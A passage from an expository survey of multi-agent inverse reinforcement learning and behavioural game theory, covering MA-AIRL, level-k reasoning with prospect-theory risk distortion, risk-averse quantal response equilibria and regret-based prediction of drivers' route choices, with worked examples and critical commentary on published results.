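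It also relies on the players' logit formulas being compatible, meaning that a single joint distribution could produce all of them. They are compatible if all the players share one reward function, but can be far from compatible if the players' interests conflict. In matching pennies with a prize of 1, λ = 1, and Column moving last in each round, Column makes the coins differ 73% of the time, so they differ that often in the LSBRE. An observer using the pseudolikelihood sees that Row's coin usually differs from Column's and concludes that Row wants them to differ, when Row actually wants them to match. Yu and colleagues discuss incompatibility and cite evidence that its effects are small when the formulas are estimated from a large data set, but this evidence is less reassuring when the formulas come from opposed rewards.

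### Training against a discriminator

Each player's formula still contains long-run returns, so the observer still faces a version of *Z*. MA-AIRL estimates it by sampling, with a discriminator for each player:

$$D_i(s,a)=\frac{\exp f_i(s,a)}{\exp f_i(s,a)+q_i(a_i\mid s)}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is a neural network and *q*ᵢ is a policy that imitates player *i*. *D*ᵢ estimates the probability that an action came from the record rather than from *q*ᵢ. Training repeats three steps.

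1. The imitators play the game in the simulator.
2. The algorithm adjusts each *f*ᵢ to raise *D*ᵢ on recorded play and lower it on imitated play.
3. Each imitator improves its policy by reinforcement learning, with log *D*ᵢ − log(1 − *D*ᵢ) as its reward. This simplifies to *f*ᵢ − log *q*ᵢ, which is the learned reward plus a bonus for randomness.

If training succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so *D*ᵢ is ½ everywhere. Then *f*ᵢ equals log *q*ᵢ, the log-probability of the recorded player's action, so it contains no information beyond the player's policy.

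The working algorithm is less general than the theory. Each imitator chooses its action from the state alone, so the imitators act independently, unlike players in an LSBRE. In Yu and colleagues' pseudocode, the reward that trains each imitator also depends only on the state and that player's own action. Such a reward can penalize a robot for being close to another, because positions are part of the state, but it can't make stag worth hunting only if the other hunter chooses stag at the same moment.

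### Separating reward from long-run value

To see why a log-probability makes a poor reward function, consider a robot two steps from a door, with γ = 0.9. One reward function gives 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Another gives 0 for steps towards the door, −0.09 for waiting two steps away and −0.1 for waiting one step away. Both produce the same behaviour. But if someone bricks up the door, a robot with the first reward function would look for another way in, while a robot with the second could keep walking into the wall forever without penalty.

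The two reward functions are related by potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(*s'*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s'*. Φ can be any function of the state, and here it is the value of being at each distance from the door. These additions cancel along a trajectory, as *V* did in the feasible set for Nash play, so they don't change which policy is best. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that shaping also leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

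MA-AIRL tries to separate the two parts by giving *f*ᵢ the form

$$f_i(s,a,s')=g_i(s,a)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s)$$

The function *h*ᵢ is meant to absorb the long-run value and leave the reward in *g*ᵢ. In the single-player version of the method, *g* and *h* recover the true reward and value up to a constant under suitable assumptions. Yu and colleagues prove no such result for games. The form alone doesn't guarantee the separation, since setting *g*ᵢ to the log-probability and *h*ᵢ to zero also leaves the discriminator no better than chance.

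### Results in simulated games

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three tasks in which simulated particles move around a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to the right landmark. In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a target landmark while an adversary, which doesn't know the target, tries to push the agent away. The "experts" were agents trained on the true rewards, and their recorded play consisted of 200 episodes of 50 steps each.

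The baseline was MA-GAIL, from *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018). It also trains imitators against discriminators, but its discriminators don't contain a separate reward function. As the imitators improve, the discriminators' output approaches ½ everywhere and carries less information about rewards.

MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL both imitated the experts well. In navigation, MA-AIRL's average return was −47.5 and MA-GAIL's was −52.8, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for random play. In communication, both methods were within 0.1 of the experts' −12.7. In keep-away, MA-AIRL's adversary held an expert agent to −7.37, while MA-GAIL's held it to −6.92.

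The difference was larger for the rewards themselves. The table shows how strongly the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the rankings agree. The keep-away figures are averages over the two players.

| Task | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
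|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Communication | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Keep-away | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

These correlations are encouraging for the cooperative tasks. In keep-away, the correlation of 0.69 means that a linear function of the learned rewards explains only about half of the variation in the true ones. A correlation also doesn't show whether the learned rewards have the right scale, or whether they are accurate in situations that didn't arise in the trajectories used to compute it.

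### Rewards that reproduce play but miss the game

A reward function can explain one group's play perfectly and still fail when a player plays with someone new. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* using their own simple method, which treats each player as a single decision-maker and holds the other players' policies fixed as observed. They prove that in matrix games, policies learned this way are close to an equilibrium under the true rewards.

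They applied the method to Chicken, where two drivers approach a junction. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the other gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −10. The observer sees one driver always swerve and the other always go straight. The method infers that the first driver gets 0.5 more from swerving than from going straight, whatever the other does, and that the second gets 0.5 more from going straight. Under these rewards, the drivers have no conflict. The inferred rewards also predict that the first driver would swerve against someone who always swerves, although going straight would be better under the true payoffs.

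Fu and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, player-agnostic rationality. For every player *i* and every possible policy of the others, the learned reward *R̂*ᵢ and the true reward *R*ᵢ must satisfy

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}\hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\varepsilon$$

The idea is sound, but the formula doesn't quite capture it because it compares the best achievable rewards rather than the actions that achieve them. If one action is truly worth 1 and another 0, a learned reward with the two values swapped would pass. A better measure is how much true reward a player loses by following the learned reward against new opponents, which is close to what the experiment measured.

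The experiment used a simulated first-price auction, in which the highest of four bidders wins and pays its own bid. Fu and colleagues learned the first bidder's reward, lowered the average value that the other three placed on the item by 1, and let all four reach a new equilibrium.

| First bidder's strategy | Payoff against original rivals | Payoff against new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
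| Copies its old bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Learned reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Learned reward, one unknown valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the new rivals, the neural-network reward did no better than copying. The version that assumed the rules of the auction and learned only how much the bidder valued the item achieved 99% of the best payoff. Fu and colleagues didn't run this test on MA-AIRL, but its rewards are also neural networks fitted to one group's play, so the same failure seems likely. They suggest either restricting the rewards enough for the data to identify them, as in the auction, or observing the same player against different opponents.

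### Two alternatives for dynamic games

Two other approaches make stronger assumptions about the game and avoid the artificial turn-taking of the LSBRE. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021; journal version 2023) studies players with continuous states and actions, such as cars. The observer knows the dynamics, and each player's cost is a weighted sum of known features. The players give logit responses to each other's policies, as in a QRE.

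When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, each player's action follows a normal distribution centred on the action it would take in the game without noise. The distribution is widest in the directions where deviations raise the player's cost least. For other games, the algorithm repeatedly solves a linear-quadratic approximation around the current trajectory. To learn the reward weights, it simulates play, compares the average features with those in the recorded interactions, and adjusts one player's weights at a time until the averages match.

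Mehr and colleagues tried this on 87 recorded merges at a motorway entrance in China. Their method predicted positions better than a baseline that ignores how the cars respond to each other, and about as well as a standard hand-designed model of drivers. It predicted an average speed of 3.37 metres per second for the merging car, while the actual average was 3.27 and the baseline predicted 2.95. But it overestimated the average gap to the car behind, predicting 8.7 metres when the actual figure was 7.4, a larger error than either alternative made. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so these results test the method's predictions but not the rewards it inferred.

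Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, work with small, discrete games in which no player can affect another's movements. The players interact only through their rewards:

$$r_i=b_i+\sum_j C_{ij}\,y_j$$

The vector *y*ⱼ records how often player *j* visits each state and takes each action there, discounted over time. In a soft-Bellman equilibrium, every player gives a logit response to the resulting long-run returns. Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if each *C*ᵢᵢ is negative semidefinite, and that it is unique if *C* + *C*ᵀ is also negative semidefinite. This is the earlier condition for matrix games, with the sign reversed because these are rewards rather than costs. The model oddly implies that a driver who dislikes crowded junctions is put off by a junction that others use often, even if the driver is never there at the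 same time as them.

To infer *b* and *C*, the algorithm computes the equilibrium, differentiates through its equations and adjusts the parameters to bring the predicted frequencies closer to the observed ones. Chen and colleagues tested it in simulation, with two predators and a prey on a five-by-five grid. The squared error in the frequencies fell below 1, while a baseline without the interaction terms finished above 590 on average. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a player whose reward can be set freely for every state and action can reproduce any policy that uses every action, by taking the log-probabilities as its rewards. The baseline therefore probably failed because of the optimisation, or limits on the parameters, rather than the missing interaction. A good fit is also unsurprising when *C* can have around 140,000 entries and the data consist of 375 frequencies.

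| | MA-AIRL | Maximum-entropy dynamic games | Soft-Bellman equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Large or continuous | Continuous | Few and discrete |
| Dynamics | Unknown, but needs a simulator | Known | Separate for each player |
| Rewards | Neural networks | Weighted known features | Linear in others' visit frequencies |
| Players respond to | Others' current actions | Others' policies | Others' long-run frequencies |
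| Unique equilibrium | Yes, given an order of turns | Not in general | Under a condition on *C* |

### Private rewards and concern for others

All three methods give each player a single reward function, although a person may act partly for someone else's benefit. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer the two motives separately. In a group of *n*, player *i* acts on the reward

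$$R_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{c_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k)$$

where *r*ᵢ is its private reward and *c*ᵢ its altruism. A selfish player has *c*ᵢ = 0, a spiteful one has a negative *c*ᵢ, and a player with *c*ᵢ = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own. The model assumes that the players know each other's private rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may want to help, or may simply enjoy passing them. Observing one pair is often not enough to tell these motives apart. In this model, the colleague's immediate reward doesn't depend on what the cook does, so altruism affects the cook's choices only through the later states they lead to. In a game with a single step, it would have no effect. Even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is, the shaping ambiguity remains.

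Villin and Dimitrakakis resolve this by observing the same players in different groups, much as Fu and colleagues suggested. A new partner changes what the cook's actions lead to and whose rewards the cook takes into account. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each player appears in two groups whose dynamics differ enough, the observer can determine everyone's altruism exactly and their private rewards up to a constant. If there is one more player than a group holds, three groups can be enough. The theorem also needs the partners' private rewards to vary, a condition they don't state. If those rewards are constant, the cook's altruism never affects its behaviour.

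Their preferred method is Bayesian and doesn't need to compute an equilibrium. It samples policies that are plausible given the record, then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are close to logit responses to each other. They tested it on random three-player games with 512 states, using four groups drawn from four players, and scaled the errors so that random guessing scores 1. The error in altruism was 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. MA-AIRL, which they adapted to this reward model, scored 3.3, much worse than guessing, but it had data from only one group and wasn't designed for this purpose.

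In a second test, two of three simulated cooks worked each shift, and all three were selfish or slightly spiteful. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the cooks' private rewards and built an artificial partner with adjustable altruism, meaning the weight it gave to a colleague's rewards. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairings, the partner behaved almost as it would have with the true rewards, even at levels of altruism that no cook had shown. When they were inferred from a single pairing with MAMQL, a 2025 method by Haynam and colleagues, making the partner more altruistic did not help the colleague and sometimes did harm, because the colleague's inferred rewards were wrong.

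Different groups can't separate altruism from differences in rationality. The theorem assumes that all players share a known λ. If they don't, an observer who assumes they do will estimate the cook's altruism towards a colleague as

$$\hat c_{\text{cook}}=c_{\text{cook}}\,\frac{\lambda_{\text{cook}}}{\lambda_{\text{colleague}}}$$

A careful cook with *c* = 0.5 would appear to have *c* = 1 if its colleague were half as careful. The colleague's carelessness makes its preferences look weak, so the cook seems to give them more weight than it does.

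## Two people leaving a room, with limited reasoning and distorted risk

In most of the models so far, players make random errors but anticipate each other correctly. Two people heading for the same door can also misjudge who will go first, or worry too much about an unlikely collision. Tian and colleagues model both tendencies with a bounded risk-sensitive Markov game, in which each player reasons about the other to a limited depth and weighs probabilities in a distorted way. They use this model to design policies and learn rewards, and test it on two simulated people who have to leave a room without colliding.

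### Evidence for limited reasoning

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested how well QRE, which models noisy choices, and level-k, which models limited reasoning, each predict what people do in games they play only once. They fitted the models to nine-tenths of the games, scored each model by the probability it gave to people's choices in the remaining tenth, and repeated this for many splits.

QRE predicted significantly better than plain level-k on five data sets, and plain level-k predicted better on five others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which combines the two, predicted best on the pooled data, and on most of the individual data sets no other model did significantly better. These results support adding limited reasoning to the logit response, but not replacing one with the other.

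The fitted parameters are less trustworthy as a description of how people think. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that some parameters of quantal level-k had values that did not fit their intended meaning, and that a simpler variant predicted better. They also examined a cognitive hierarchy model, in which players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels and only level-0 players choose at random. Earlier work had recommended an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning for this model, but the estimate from the pooled data was between 0.51 and 0.59. Under the model's Poisson distribution, an average of 0.55 implies that 58% of people choose at random. More likely, the model has no other way to account for mistakes, so it classifies people who make them as level 0.

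All this evidence comes from unrepeated two-player matrix games. People leaving a room have had a lot of practice and can watch each other move, so the evidence only indirectly supports using level-k to model them.

### Cumulative prospect theory

The second tendency comes from cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. A gain of *x* has value *x*^α, with α usually below 1, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. A loss of *x* has value −*cx*^α, where *c* is above 1 because people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

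People also replace each probability *p* by a weight. A common formula is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here γ sets the strength of the distortion, and γ = 1 means no distortion. (The discount factor, called γ in earlier sections, is δ here.) At γ = 0.5, the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.949 and 0.316, and the square of their sum is 1.6. A probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.949/1.6, or about 0.59, and a probability of 0.1 gets 0.316/1.6, or about 0.20. At this γ, the formula gives too much weight to probabilities below about 0.28 and too little to those above it.

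With more than two outcomes, the theory applies *w* to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is *w* of the chance of getting at least that much, minus *w* of the chance of getting more. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1, 5 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.1. At γ = 0.5, the weights on these outcomes are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.41. If we ignore the curvature of the value function, the gamble is worth 3.95 to this person, although it pays 5 on average.

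Distorted weights can make the same person cautious in one situation and reckless in another. Someone who gives too much weight to small chances avoids a gamble they are very likely to win, because they might win nothing, but takes a gamble they are unlikely to win, because they might win.

### Policies level by level

The analyst computes the players' policies starting from a level-0 rule. Wright and Leyton-Brown let level-0 players choose at random. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021), a companion paper on driving, uses a level-0 player that treats everyone else as a stationary object and maximises its immediate reward. Each higher level then gives a logit response to the level below.

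In this example, two people reach a doorway, and each either goes or waits. Going through alone is worth 5, waiting is worth 2 and colliding is worth 0. We set λ = 1 and use the stationary-object rule for level 0.

1. A level-0 person expects the other to stay put, so going looks better by 3. They go 95% of the time.
2. A level-1 person expects a level-0 opponent, who waits only 5% of the time. Going is worth 0.24 on average and waiting is worth 2, so they go 15% of the time.
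3. A level-2 person expects a level-1 opponent, who waits 85% of the time. Going is worth 4.27 on average, so they go 91% of the time.

Now suppose both people distort probabilities with γ = 0.5, and each expects the other to do the same. The level-1 person treats the 5% chance of a clear doorway as 15%, and goes 23% of the time. The level-2 person faces a 23% chance of a collision, treats it as 52%, and goes only 60% of the time. The same distortion makes the level-1 person bolder and the level-2 person more cautious. The table shows how often exactly one person goes, which is the only outcome where someone gets through safely.

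| Levels of the two people | Success without distortion | Success with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 and 2 | 79% | 55% |
| 2 and 2 | 17% | 48% |

Without distortion, two level-1 people usually both wait, and two level-2 people usually collide. The mixed pair does best because the level-2 person correctly expects the level-1 person to wait. Distortion makes everyone less predictable, which helps the pairs who would otherwise make the same choice and hurts the mixed pair. Tian and colleagues also saw both risk-averse and risk-seeking behaviour in the full grid world.

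These predictions depend heavily on the level-0 rule. If level-0 people choose at random and nobody distorts probabilities, the level-1 person goes 62% of the time and the level-2 person 47%, so the lower-level person is now the bolder one.

### Value iteration with distorted expectations

In a Markov game, each level also has to plan ahead. If all outcomes are gains, the value of state *s* to a level-*k* player satisfies

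$$V_k(s)=\max_a\sum_b \rho_{k-1}(s,a,b)\;u\big(r(s,a,b)+\delta V_k(s')\big)$$

where *a* is the player's own action, *b* is the opponent's, *s'* is the state that follows, and *u* is the value function of prospect theory. The weights ρ come from applying *w* to the opponent's level-(*k* − 1) policy. The analyst starts with a guess for *V*, puts it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeats until the values settle. This procedure is called value iteration. The sum for each action then takes the place of the expected reward in the logit formula. The maximum means that players plan as if they will choose perfectly from the next step on, even though their actual choices are noisy.

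The opponent's policy is already fixed when the analyst solves for level *k*, so each level is an ordinary single-player problem. This is a big practical advantage over QRE, which *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* notes is generally as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium. Each level also has only one policy, so the analyst doesn't have to determine which equilibrium the players will settle on.

Tian and colleagues prove that the procedure converges if the rewards stay within certain bounds. To see why bounds are needed, suppose two guesses for *V* differ by at most 1, and so by at most δ after discounting. For gains, the weights add up to 1, so averaging can't increase the difference. But the slope of *x*^α is infinite at zero, so *u* can magnify small differences between values near zero. If every reward is at least 1, the slope is never more than α, and each round multiplies the difference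 by at most αδ. Losses are harder because the difference is also multiplied by *c*. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of *c* = 2.25 and δ = 0.9, a difference of 1 can grow to about 2.

The recursion distorts probabilities again at every step, which makes distant rewards look much less likely. Suppose a player has to get past three points, with a 90% chance of success at each, or 73% overall. Distorting the overall chance once would lower it to 45%, but distorting each 90% chance to 59% lowers the overall chance to 0.59³, or 21%. People may not be this pessimistic about long plans. If they aren't, an observer using this model would overestimate how much they want to reach the goal in order to explain why they persist.

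### Inferring rewards and levels together

In the inverse problem, the observer doesn't know the rewards, how deeply each player reasons or how strongly each distorts probabilities. MA-AIRL, the method for long interactions in the previous section, has no equivalent of the last two unknowns. The main steps are easiest to follow without risk distortion, which the driving paper leaves out. Let ω stand for the unknown reward parameters, such as the weights on speed and safety.

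For any candidate ω, the observer computes the policies of every level. If the levels were known, the likelihood of a recorded interaction would be the product of the probabilities of all the actions, assuming that the players choose independently in each state. Since they are unknown, the observer starts with equal probabilities for each player's possible levels and updates them after every action by Bayes' rule:

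$$\Pr(k\mid\text{record to }t)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Pr(k\mid\text{record to }t-1)$$

Without risk distortion, seeing someone go at the doorway raises the probability that they are level 2 rather than level 1 from 50% to 86%, and seeing them go a second time raises it to 97%. With distortion at γ = 0.5, the two levels behave more alike, so the first observation raises the probability only to 73%.

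The observer then looks for the ω that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{records}}\;\sum_{k}\Pr(k\mid\text{record},\omega)\,\log\Pr(\text{record}\mid k,\omega)$$

where *k* now stands for the levels of all the players. Tian and colleagues describe this as an approximation to the log-likelihood. By Bayes' rule, it equals the log-likelihood minus the entropy of the observer's beliefs about the levels, plus a constant. It therefore slightly favours rewards that make the levels easy to tell apart. This hardly matters for long interactions, which leave little doubt about the levels, but it could bias the rewards inferred from short ones.

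To improve ω step by step, the observer needs the gradient of this objective, but the maximum in the value recursion has no derivative where two actions tie. The driving paper replaces it with a smooth function of the action values *Q*:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)\;\approx\;\Big(\sum_a Q(s,a)^{\kappa}\Big)^{1/\kappa}$$

For action values of 5 and 4, κ = 2 gives 6.40 and κ = 10 gives 5.05, so a larger κ is more accurate. The formula works only if the values are positive. For values of −1 and −5, κ = 10 gives 5, which is close to neither. This is another reason to keep the rewards within bounds.

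Write *M*(*s'*) for the smoothed maximum in the next state. The gradient of a level-*k* player's action value is then

$$\frac{\partial Q_k(s,a)}{\partial\omega}=\sum_b\left[\frac{\partial\pi_{k-1}(b\mid s)}{\partial\omega}\big(r+\delta M(s')\big)+\pi_{k-1}(b\mid s)\Big(\frac{\partial r}{\partial\omega}+\delta\frac{\partial M(s')}{\partial\omega}\Big)\right]$$

The first term describes how a change in ω alters what the player expects the opponent to do, and the second describes how it alters the player's own rewards. The gradient of the level-0 policy is easy to compute, and the gradient at each level gives the gradient at the next. At each level the equation has the same form as the value recursion, so the observer can again solve it by repeated substitution.

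Because of the first term, one player's behaviour is evidence about the other's rewards. If a driver brakes early for an approaching car, the observer learns something about what that driver thinks the other driver wants. This inference is sound only if the players know each other's rewards, as the model assumes. The model also assumes that each player expects its opponents to have the same λ as it does.

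The search can end at a local optimum, so the observer should start it from several different points.

### Results in the grid world

Tian and colleagues tested their algorithm on demonstrations from two simulated players leaving a room. It recovered the players' reasoning levels and how strongly they distorted risk. The rewards it inferred were closer to the true ones than those from a baseline that assumed risk-neutral players.

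The baseline modelled neither limited reasoning nor risk distortion, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Two more baselines, each with one of these features, would have separated their effects. The full method's win is also unsurprising, since the demonstrations came from the same model that the algorithm was fitting. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover rewards, levels and distortion when its assumptions are true.

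An observer of real people would also have to guess the level-0 rule, the amount of noise in the players' choices and the curvature of their value functions. Fixing the noise removes the ambiguity between λ and the scale of the rewards, but the doorway example shows how much the other assumptions matter.

Suppose the observer sees a level-1 person go 23% of the time and a level-2 person go 60% of the time, and knows their levels, λ and how level-0 people act. With γ = 0.5, these frequencies imply the true payoffs, 5 for going through alone and 2 for waiting. An observer who assumes no distortion instead gets 2.2 and 1.3, which fit the frequencies just as well, because two frequencies can't determine two payoffs and γ. More data help only if they come from situations where the two explanations predict clearly different behavior. For someone facing a person who waits half the time, the first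 explanation predicts going 44% of the time and the second 45%. If the doorway were certain to be clear, the predictions would be 95% and 71%. In a grid world the same rewards apply in many different states, so the data probably include some situations that distinguish the explanations, but no theorem guarantees it.

A mistake about someone's level can be worse. Suppose the observer mistakes an undistorted level-2 person, who goes 91% of the time, for a level-1 person. The observer then believes that this person expects the other to go too, but walks into the doorway anyway. To explain this, the observer has to infer that the person values a collision at 4.2, almost as much as getting through safely. A robot that relied on this estimate would treat an ordinary person as someone who doesn't mind being hit.

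### Drivers merging on a motorway

The companion paper applies limited reasoning, without risk distortion, to real traffic. Tian and colleagues used recordings of forced merges, in which a car has to move into an occupied lane before its own lane ends. They trained on 30 interactions and tested on 15. They modeled each driver's reward as a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety, and divided the cars' positions and speeds into a grid of 250,000 states.

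The researchers compared their method with two others. The first assumed that every driver reasons to level 1. The second assigned one driver to lead and one to follow, and gave each driver the other's actual trajectory in advance. They then simulated the test merges with the rewards and the interaction model from each method.

| Method | Average distance from real trajectories | Correct decisions to yield or not |
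|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

In one test merge, both drivers first accelerated. The merging driver then slowed slightly and sped up again when the other gave way. The method with inferred levels reproduced this. When everyone was simulated as level 1, both drivers tried to yield until the merging driver ran out of road, much as two level-1 people at the doorway usually both wait.

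The results are encouraging, but the test set has only 15 merges. The scores of 93% and 73% probably correspond to 14 and 11 correct outcomes, a difference of three merges. The method that infers levels can also give each driver a different policy, and the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from this flexibility and how much from people really reasoning to different depths.

The evidence for the inferred rewards is again indirect. According to those rewards, merging drivers balanced all three features, while drivers already in the lane cared mainly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues think this fits the common experience that drivers with the right of way leave safety to others. But the driver in the lane may care just as much about safety and expect the other to yield. The method can attribute a refusal to yield to either a higher level of reasoning or a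 lower weight on safety, and the two may be hard to tell apart in a short merge. The difference matters for an automated car because a driver who expects others to yield will probably brake when one doesn't, whereas a driver who cares little about safety may not.

When the researchers started the leader-and-follower method from 15 random points, its weights for the driver in the lane fell into two groups, one emphasising safety and the other progress. They attribute this split to the assigned roles. A single run would not have revealed the two groups, which is a good reason to repeat the search with any of these methods.

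The paper also tested its method on simulated players in the merging scenario and in a version of Pac-Man. The inferred weights correlated strongly with the true ones, but Tian and colleagues call the comparison with other methods a sanity check, because the simulated players followed the paper's own model. They concede that a driver's level may not stay constant. In the traffic recordings, they noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete at first for the higher level, to dominate the interaction.

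### Risk aversion and tractable equilibria

Level-k is easy to compute because players don't need correct beliefs about each other. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) keeps the equilibrium and makes it tractable by assuming that players are risk-averse as well as noisy. These players prefer a safer return to a slightly higher average one. They dislike only the randomness in their opponents' choices. If they also disliked the randomness in their own, an equilibrium might not exist.

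Each player imagines an adversary who replaces the opponent's policy with a worse one, but pays a penalty for straying too far from it. If the opponent's real policy is ν, the player values action *a* at

$$\min_{p}\Big[\sum_b p(b)\,R(a,b)+\frac1\tau D(p,\nu)\Big]$$

where *p* is the adversary's policy, *D* measures its distance from ν, and a larger τ means more risk aversion. At the doorway, suppose the other person waits 85% of the time. Going is worth 4.27 on average. With τ = 1 and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) as *D*, the adversary lowers the chance that the other person waits from 85% to 16%. The player then values going at 1.97, slightly less than waiting. A prospect-theory player can overvalue a long shot, but this player never values an action at more than its average payoff.

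A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of policies in which every player responds noisily to these cautious valuations. Adding an imagined adversary for each player turns a two-player game into a four-player game, where each real player is in a zero-sum contest with its own adversary. The real players still affect each other, because each adversary's penalty depends on what the other real player does. But if the players are noisy and risk-averse enough, this effect is too weak to disrupt the zero-sum structure. Simple algorithms that keep each player's regret low then find the equilibrium if we average the policies over time.

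For logit players and the divergence above, the condition in Mazumdar and colleagues' theorem becomes

$$\tau_1\tau_2\;\ge\;\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

The condition requires players who choose more carefully to be more risk-averse. It does not depend on the payoffs, so it can be checked without knowing the game. This independence is surprising because higher stakes usually make equilibria harder to compute. Here, higher stakes also strengthen the adversary. When the payoffs are large, the players prepare for something close to the worst case, and their opponents' likely actions matter much less.

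Mazumdar and colleagues extend the result to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) covers two-player games without a fixed end, provided the discount factor is below a limit that depends on the players' noise and risk aversion. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) uses the same four-player construction for actor-critic learning, in which an algorithm improves a policy and an estimate of its value together.

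Mazumdar and colleagues show that RQEs within the tractable region can match people's average play in 13 matrix games to within 1%, and they offer this as evidence that the condition is realistic. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they chose four parameters separately for each game (a noise level and a degree of risk aversion for each player), while average play in a two-by-two game consists of only two numbers. A better test would fit the parameters to some games and predict play in the others, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did.

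The extra caution can also remove good equilibria. The stag hunt has three QREs at λ = 4, so noise alone doesn't ensure a unique equilibrium, although *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists uniqueness in every finite game among the benefits of entropy regularisation. If both hunters also have τ = 4, which just satisfies the condition, the only remaining equilibrium is one where each hunter chooses stag about 2% of the time. Even a hunter whose partner chose stag 98% of the time would choose it only about 30% of the time. The algorithm would reliably find this equilibrium, but a planner who wanted the hunters to cooperate would have to change their payoffs or make them less cautious.

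## Auction bidders who are still learning

An advertiser who is new to an online auction tries a bid, sees the results and adjusts. Such bids don't come from a fixed policy, so neither an equilibrium nor a fixed level of reasoning describes them well. An observer can instead assume only that the advertiser has low regret, meaning that no single bid, repeated throughout, would have earned it much more. Many simple learning algorithms achieve low regret, even if the player sees only its own payoffs. This assumption is weaker than Nash equilibrium, in which players have no regret, and it doesn't require a model of noise such as the logit response.

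### Predictions that hold for every reward

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) uses regret to predict behaviour without first choosing a reward function. In its main example, seven drivers choose routes home. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as travel time and fuel. The observer knows the features but not the weights *w*, which all the drivers share.

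Regret here is the most that any driver could gain, on average, from a switch such as taking the back road whenever it would have taken the motorway. Let σ be the distribution of the drivers' joint choices, and let *r*_f(σ) list the average changes in a driver's features from switch *f*. Since the observer doesn't know *w*, Waugh and colleagues require the predicted distribution σ̂ to have no more regret than the observed one for every possible *w*:

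$$\max_f\,\langle r_f(\hat\sigma),w\rangle\;\le\;\max_f\,\langle r_f(\sigma),w\rangle\quad\text{for all } w$$

If the drivers have low regret under their true weights, the prediction does too, whatever those weights are.

The formula's infinitely many conditions reduce to a finite set of linear ones, which require each predicted vector *r*_f(σ̂) to be a weighted average of the observed vectors. This is sufficient because a weighted average can't score higher than the best of its components. It is also necessary because, if a predicted vector lay outside the set of such averages, a plane would separate it from that set, and the direction perpendicular to the plane would give a *w* under which the prediction has more regret.

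Many distributions usually satisfy these constraints. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no patterns beyond those the constraints require. This distribution gives low probability to outcomes the drivers would regret. The observer has to estimate only the average feature changes, so the amount of data needed doesn't depend on the number of outcomes and grows with the logarithm of the number of switches and features.

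With four routes and seven drivers, there are over 16,000 possible outcomes. In simulation, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to become more accurate than the method. Waugh and colleagues then predicted behaviour in four altered games, with an extra road, an extra driver, a fuel shortage or roadworks. The method's prediction errors were between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic model that used the same features but ignored the drivers' incentives to switch routes. Guessing uniformly would have given an error of about 6.8, and knowing the true behaviour would have given about 2.7.

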